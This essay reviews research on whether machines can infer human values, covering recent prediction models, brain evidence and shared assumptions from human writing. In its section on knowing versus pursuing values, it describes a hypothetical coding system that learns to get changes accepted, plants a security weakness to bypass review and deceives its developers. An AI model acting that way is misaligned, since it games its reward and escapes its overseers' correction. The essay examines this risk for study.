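A quantity that predicts well may also mix several motives. A single number for Miriam's keenness on vaccination could combine her wish to avoid flu, her wish for approval and her habit of going every November. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works on how language models handle people's differing preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a component of a model that predicts people's choices well need not correspond to a stable value. They recommend checking whether the component stays the same when researchers resample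 the data, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds anything to simple facts about the person. They would also have people confirm any value label that researchers attach to it. These checks are sensible, but a component that correctly represented Priya's wish for influence could fail the last one, because she would not recognise that wish in herself.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. What Priya enjoys, what she says about herself, what she would choose after a week's thought and what she wishes she wanted all help to predict her. An excellent predictor would represent all of them, and they may support different conclusions about whether she values influence. Better prediction would describe each more accurately, but deciding which counts as her value takes a normative assumption. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026)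 questions a similar step in current practice, the assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

### What current models can infer

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present Chiron, a language model that scores people on 109 psychological attributes and predicts their answers and choices. They trained and tested it on 288,307 records, including synthetic ones and questionnaires, essays and social media posts from real people.

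In one test, Chiron scored people on nine attributes from their writing, and researchers compared the scores with those people's questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.390, which means the scores account for about 15% of the variation in people's self-reports. Three leading general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 0.320 to 0.353. The nine attributes were emotions and traits such as anxiety and extraversion, not values. Chiron also scores the values on Schwartz's list, but it was trained to do this on synthetic questionnaires and stories.

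In another test, Chiron used part of a person's record to predict answers that the researchers had withheld. On 25 kinds of record that its training had covered using other people's data, it was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the best other model. On four questionnaires excluded from its training, its lead was smaller, at 39.1% to 37.0%. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from familiarity with the kind of question, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict attitudes to unprecedented outcomes.

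Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) look at values more directly in *VISTA*. Their system turns a person's survey answers into a profile of 32 numbers, each with a measure of uncertainty, and uses the profile to predict the person's other answers. They tested it on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics, ethics and other topics. After seeing about 130 answers from each person, the system predicted 78.9% of the rest correctly, about six percentage points more than the 72.7% it predicted without any information about the individual. On a second survey, of 858 Americans, the improvement was only about two points.

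Most of the improvement on the World Values Survey came from very few questions:

| Questions asked, out of 131 | Share of the full questionnaire's improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 8.1 on average, when VISTA chose to stop | 93.5% |

Eight questions reveal a lot about a person's other answers because answers to this survey are closely related. The main difference that VISTA's profiles captured is where people fall on a scale from religious and traditional views to secular ones, which affects their answers on many topics. Once the system has placed someone on that scale, most of the remaining questions add little information.

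Both research teams checked their predictions about individuals against what those individuals said. Wu and Bodhwani ran no test of their own, and the human evidence they recommend is mainly survey answers, ratings and other judgements that people give knowingly. None of this work tested values that people could not report.

Testing for such values would require a standard other than people's own accounts. If Chiron correctly concluded from Priya's messages that she cares about influence, a comparison with her questionnaire would count this as an error. Training it on such comparisons would teach it to repeat people's mistakes about themselves. Researchers could instead check whether a program's scores predict what people later do, and how content they are with it, better than people's own accounts do. Surveys are a weak substitute for this test, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reported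 values correlate only modestly with behaviour.

### More data, computing power and experiments

More records of behaviour would reduce errors from small samples and include more of the rare occasions when two of a person's values conflict. They would not help to choose between reward functions that fit the complete policy equally well. VISTA's results suggest that the benefit of more data can level off long before the complete policy is known, since more than 120 further questions added almost nothing and the system still got about a fifth of the answers wrong. More answers of the same kind would probably not help this system much, though a better model might extract more from the answers it already had.

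More computing power would make some difficult calculations practical, such as considering every way to divide a journey into routines. It would also let a machine model the limits of a person's reasoning. Suppose Miriam picks the more expensive of two loans when comparing them requires calculating compound interest, but the cheaper one whenever the bank prints the total cost. A machine that could estimate how hard each comparison was for her would conclude that she wants to pay less and that choosing the more expensive loan was a mistake.

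The rule behind this inference is to trust people's easy choices more than their hard ones. It works for the chess novice, who takes a checkmate when she sees one but misses deeper threats. But the rule is another normative assumption, and no amount of computing power can show where it should apply. It gives the wrong answer for a smoker who wants to stop, because lighting a cigarette is an easy choice.

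A machine could also run experiments on simulated people, which would avoid the danger and expense of offering real people extreme choices. Chiron gives some early evidence that this is possible for groups. Ye and colleagues had it imitate the participants in 15 social science studies left out of its training. It got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of 42 comparisons, and across 25 effects, its estimates of effect size correlated at 0.873 with the real results. It scored lower than the other models at predicting which effects would be statistically significant, partly because the score rewards models that predict significance for nearly every effect.

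A simulation helps only to the extent that the model behind it is right. If a machine wrongly gives exercise a weight of 0.9 for Tomas and offers a simulated Tomas the exercise pill, the simulation will take it and leave the running club. A machine with Tomas's complete policy will correctly predict what the real Tomas would choose, but will still have to decide whether that choice expresses his values or is a lapse he would regret.

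Better questions would save people time and could settle many uncertain rankings. VISTA already chooses its own questions. After each answer, it draws 64 possible profiles of the person that are consistent with all their answers so far. A question is worth asking if the profiles give different answers to it and those differences go along with different answers to other questions. VISTA stops when the expected benefit of the best remaining question is only a small fraction of the first question's. On the World Values Survey, standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale, recovered only about 42% of the improvement at its best stopping point. On the second survey, it did about as well as VISTA.

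This method selects questions whose answers help predict a person's other answers. If Priya sincerely denies caring about influence whenever anyone asks, a machine that chooses questions this way will become more confident that she does not care. Wu and Bodhwani add that people cannot choose a view that nobody offers them. A superintelligence could think of options that no survey writer would, but people may form preferences about such unfamiliar options only as they answer.

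### Evidence from inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that looking inside a person's head can get around it. Two programs can produce the same output in every situation and still work differently inside, so reading them gives information that the theorem does not take into account. In people, he would look for the mental models they use to represent situations and for their judgements of which situations are better or worse.

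This could distinguish the novice who wants to win from the one who wants to lose and plans backwards. The thought of winning would carry a favourable judgement in the first novice's brain and an unfavourable one in the second's, where a later step would reverse it before she chose a move. The neuroscience that de Font-Reaulx cites suggests that brains value different outcomes in a common currency, which gives some reason to expect such judgements.

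Brain evidence might also reveal desires that never affect behaviour. A man might long to sing but be so inhibited by a childhood humiliation that he never sings, never mentions the desire, and would refuse every invitation under any conditions. He could behave exactly like a man with no interest in singing in every possible situation, though their brains might differ. Only brain evidence could reveal a value this well hidden.

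The machine would then have to decide whether the longing or the inhibition expresses what he wants. The same difficulty arises for Armstrong's proposal in general, which he acknowledges depends on a normative assumption that the judgements in people's mental models roughly match their preferences. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an observer must also decide whose judgements they are. When Miriam imagines how her sister feels about the wedding, her brain models her sister's likes and dislikes, not her own. Reflexes are another unclear case. Armstrong would count people's attitudes towards their reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves.

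The same commenter worried about machines applying people's mental models to situations they never had to deal with. Armstrong's example of such a model is "If someone is drowning, I should help them". Its terms are clear in central cases and vague at the edges. He suggests treating the preference as strong in the central cases and weaker towards the edges, where people's preferences about their own preferences would matter more. For tigers, this would mean a strong preference for protecting living ones and a weak or uncertain preference about robot ones. That seems a reasonable way to record the uncertainty, but it does not settle what a machine should do about robot tigers.

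The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not read people's mental models now or in ten years, and Armstrong conceded that this part of his idea was close to science fiction. This practical objection is weaker for a superintelligence, which might invent the tools, but it would still need an account of what to look for.

### Assumptions from human writing

Armstrong describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could learn the normative assumptions that people already share. For instance, people usually agree about whether someone is angry, and they usually agree that being drunk makes people less rational.

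Language models have probably absorbed many of these assumptions already. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would clear away an elaborate house of cards because it had no idea that anyone cared about it. By 2024, she could expect Gemini, Google's language model, to recognise that the person probably wanted to keep the house of cards. This is real progress on values too obvious to mention, since Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues had needed a special method to infer that people care about an intact vase.

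Human writing might even help with values that people cannot report, because other people notice them. Priya's colleagues may have complained to each other about how she takes over, and many novels have characters who want power and deny it. But some confident claims about what other people really want are wrong or self-serving, and a machine would need some way to tell these from the perceptive ones.

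The commenter on Armstrong's essay made the related objection that if people can misjudge one another's values, a machine that learns from their judgements has to separate the correct ones from the mistaken ones, which is the original problem again. Armstrong agreed that this was no easier than learning values directly, but did not think it insoluble. One advantage of his approach is that the assumptions, once learned, would apply to everyone, whereas one person's values do not reveal anyone else's. The approach should work best where observers mostly agree. Where they disagree, as the Americans and Indians did when explaining the same behaviour, human writing contains several competing sets of assumptions.

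Current language models are noticeably worse at recognising the views of unusual people than those of typical people. Xu and colleagues used each respondent's profile to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small language model, towards that person's views. In the 27% of cases where the respondent disagreed with the majority, the steered model chose the respondent's answer only 40.7% of the time. Random guessing would have done better, since nearly all the questions had two options, but the model was right even less often without the profile.

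Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models score people's personalities from their online posts. The scores from the three leading general-purpose models varied only about 40% as much as people's self-reports. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards agreeable, typical answers. Part of the effect may be harmless, because when there is little evidence about someone, the best guess is close to the average. But a machine that relies on what people usually want is most likely to be wrong about people with unusual values.

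### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

A machine that understood people's values perfectly would not necessarily act on them. Soares argued this by pointing out that humans understand evolution and still use contraceptives. Dragan says that around 2015 she feared systems would fail to understand what people want. By 2024 she was more concerned that a system would understand well enough, but that its training would give it a different goal.

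She illustrates this with a system that writes software. Its developers give it good feedback whenever its changes go into use. Some of the changes contain subtle faults that reviewers miss, so the system learns to get changes accepted, whether or not they do what people want. Later the developers trust it to help with AI research and give it more freedom. It can now best get changes accepted by introducing a security weakness that will let it release them without review. The system could predict that people would object, but its training didn't make their wishes its goal.

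In such a case, understanding people makes the system more dangerous, because a system that expects people to object has a reason to deceive them. If it instead believed that people wanted as many changes as possible, it would have no reason to hide what it was doing, and they could correct it. The optimist's argument could therefore be sound and the system still be untrustworthy.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model what people want and make its answer the goal. Dragan considers this promising, but she showed that a model's answers can depend on the wording of the question. She asked a model whether, if making people's lives really better were hard and costly, it would instead do something that only made them believe they were happy. The model answered no when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, on the grounds that the happiness would be fake, but yes when she asked only for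 a yes or no. One example cannot show how common such reversals are, but a goal that changes with the phrasing of a question is not safe to optimise. Dragan also told an audience member that she did not know how much current models understand about human values.

The nearest evidence about models from 2026 concerns psychological scoring, not moral questions. Ye and colleagues changed irrelevant background details in a person's record and measured how far the scores moved, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the four models they compared with Chiron, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average shift ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. Reversing the order of the evidence moved the scores by 0.04 to 0.11. For Chiron, which does not put its scores into words, both shifts were below 0.03. Recent models are still sensitive to details that should not matter, though the average effect is small. These tests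 do not show whether the same models would still give opposite answers to Dragan's question.

Turning knowledge into action can also be hard when there is no competing goal. On the World Values Survey, the part of VISTA that infers values predicted 78.9% of answers by itself. When Xu and colleagues used its profiles to steer the language model, the language model chose the right answer 64.9% of the time, which is worse than the 72.7% that the first part achieved with no information about the individual. A better steering method might close the gap, but in this case much of what the first part had learned about people did not reach the language model.

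Even if designers could extract a model's understanding of values completely, optimising for it would create a further risk. A program that recognises faces in ordinary photographs may give its highest score to a strange pattern that no person would call a face. Similarly, a model that judges everyday situations well might give its highest score to a world that people would hate, and a powerful optimiser would search for whatever scores highest.

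Designers also have to give a machine the right goal while they can still correct it. A superintelligence might understand people perfectly only once it is too powerful for anyone to change its goal. Present language models already recognise the value of a house of cards while developers can still retrain them, which is encouraging, but optimism depends on the same being true in much harder cases.

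### Where the optimists and sceptics disagree

De Font-Reaulx is optimistic because he thinks a machine could infer some values from others. Greater intelligence would help with that, since the machine would understand cause and effect better. He deliberately sets two problems aside, assuming that the machine already aims to maximise the values it infers and leaving open whether it should serve wants that depend on false beliefs.

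Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people well and can perform as well as experts, so he asks what designers would need to know beyond how to build them. If the question is badly defined, as he suspects, a superintelligence would not find an answer that humans had missed, though it could explain in more detail why there is none.

Armstrong agrees with Christiano that a machine could not infer what people want from behaviour alone, but he is more hopeful that it could do so with the help of assumptions people share. He also accepts that human values contradict one another and that the machine would have to resolve the contradictions somehow.

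All three positions are compatible with a machine inferring that nobody wants a scorpion under the bed or an engineered plague, because almost any reasonable assumptions about wants and mistakes lead to that conclusion. They differ on cases like Ingrid's. De Font-Reaulx's method could calculate what medicine is worth to her, given her belief about her father, but not whether to correct that belief before or after medical school. Armstrong would look for her preferences about how her own preferences should change. Christiano doubts whether anything about her determines the answer.

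How much this matters depends on what people ask a superintelligence to do. A machine that only had to avoid catastrophes and leave people in control of their own lives would need a much simpler account of human error than one that designed their cities. It could learn most of that account from cases where people agree, and greater intelligence would help it foresee which of its actions would be catastrophic. A machine that had to make the best possible world would need an account that also covered disputed cases, and someone would have to choose the assumptions for those.
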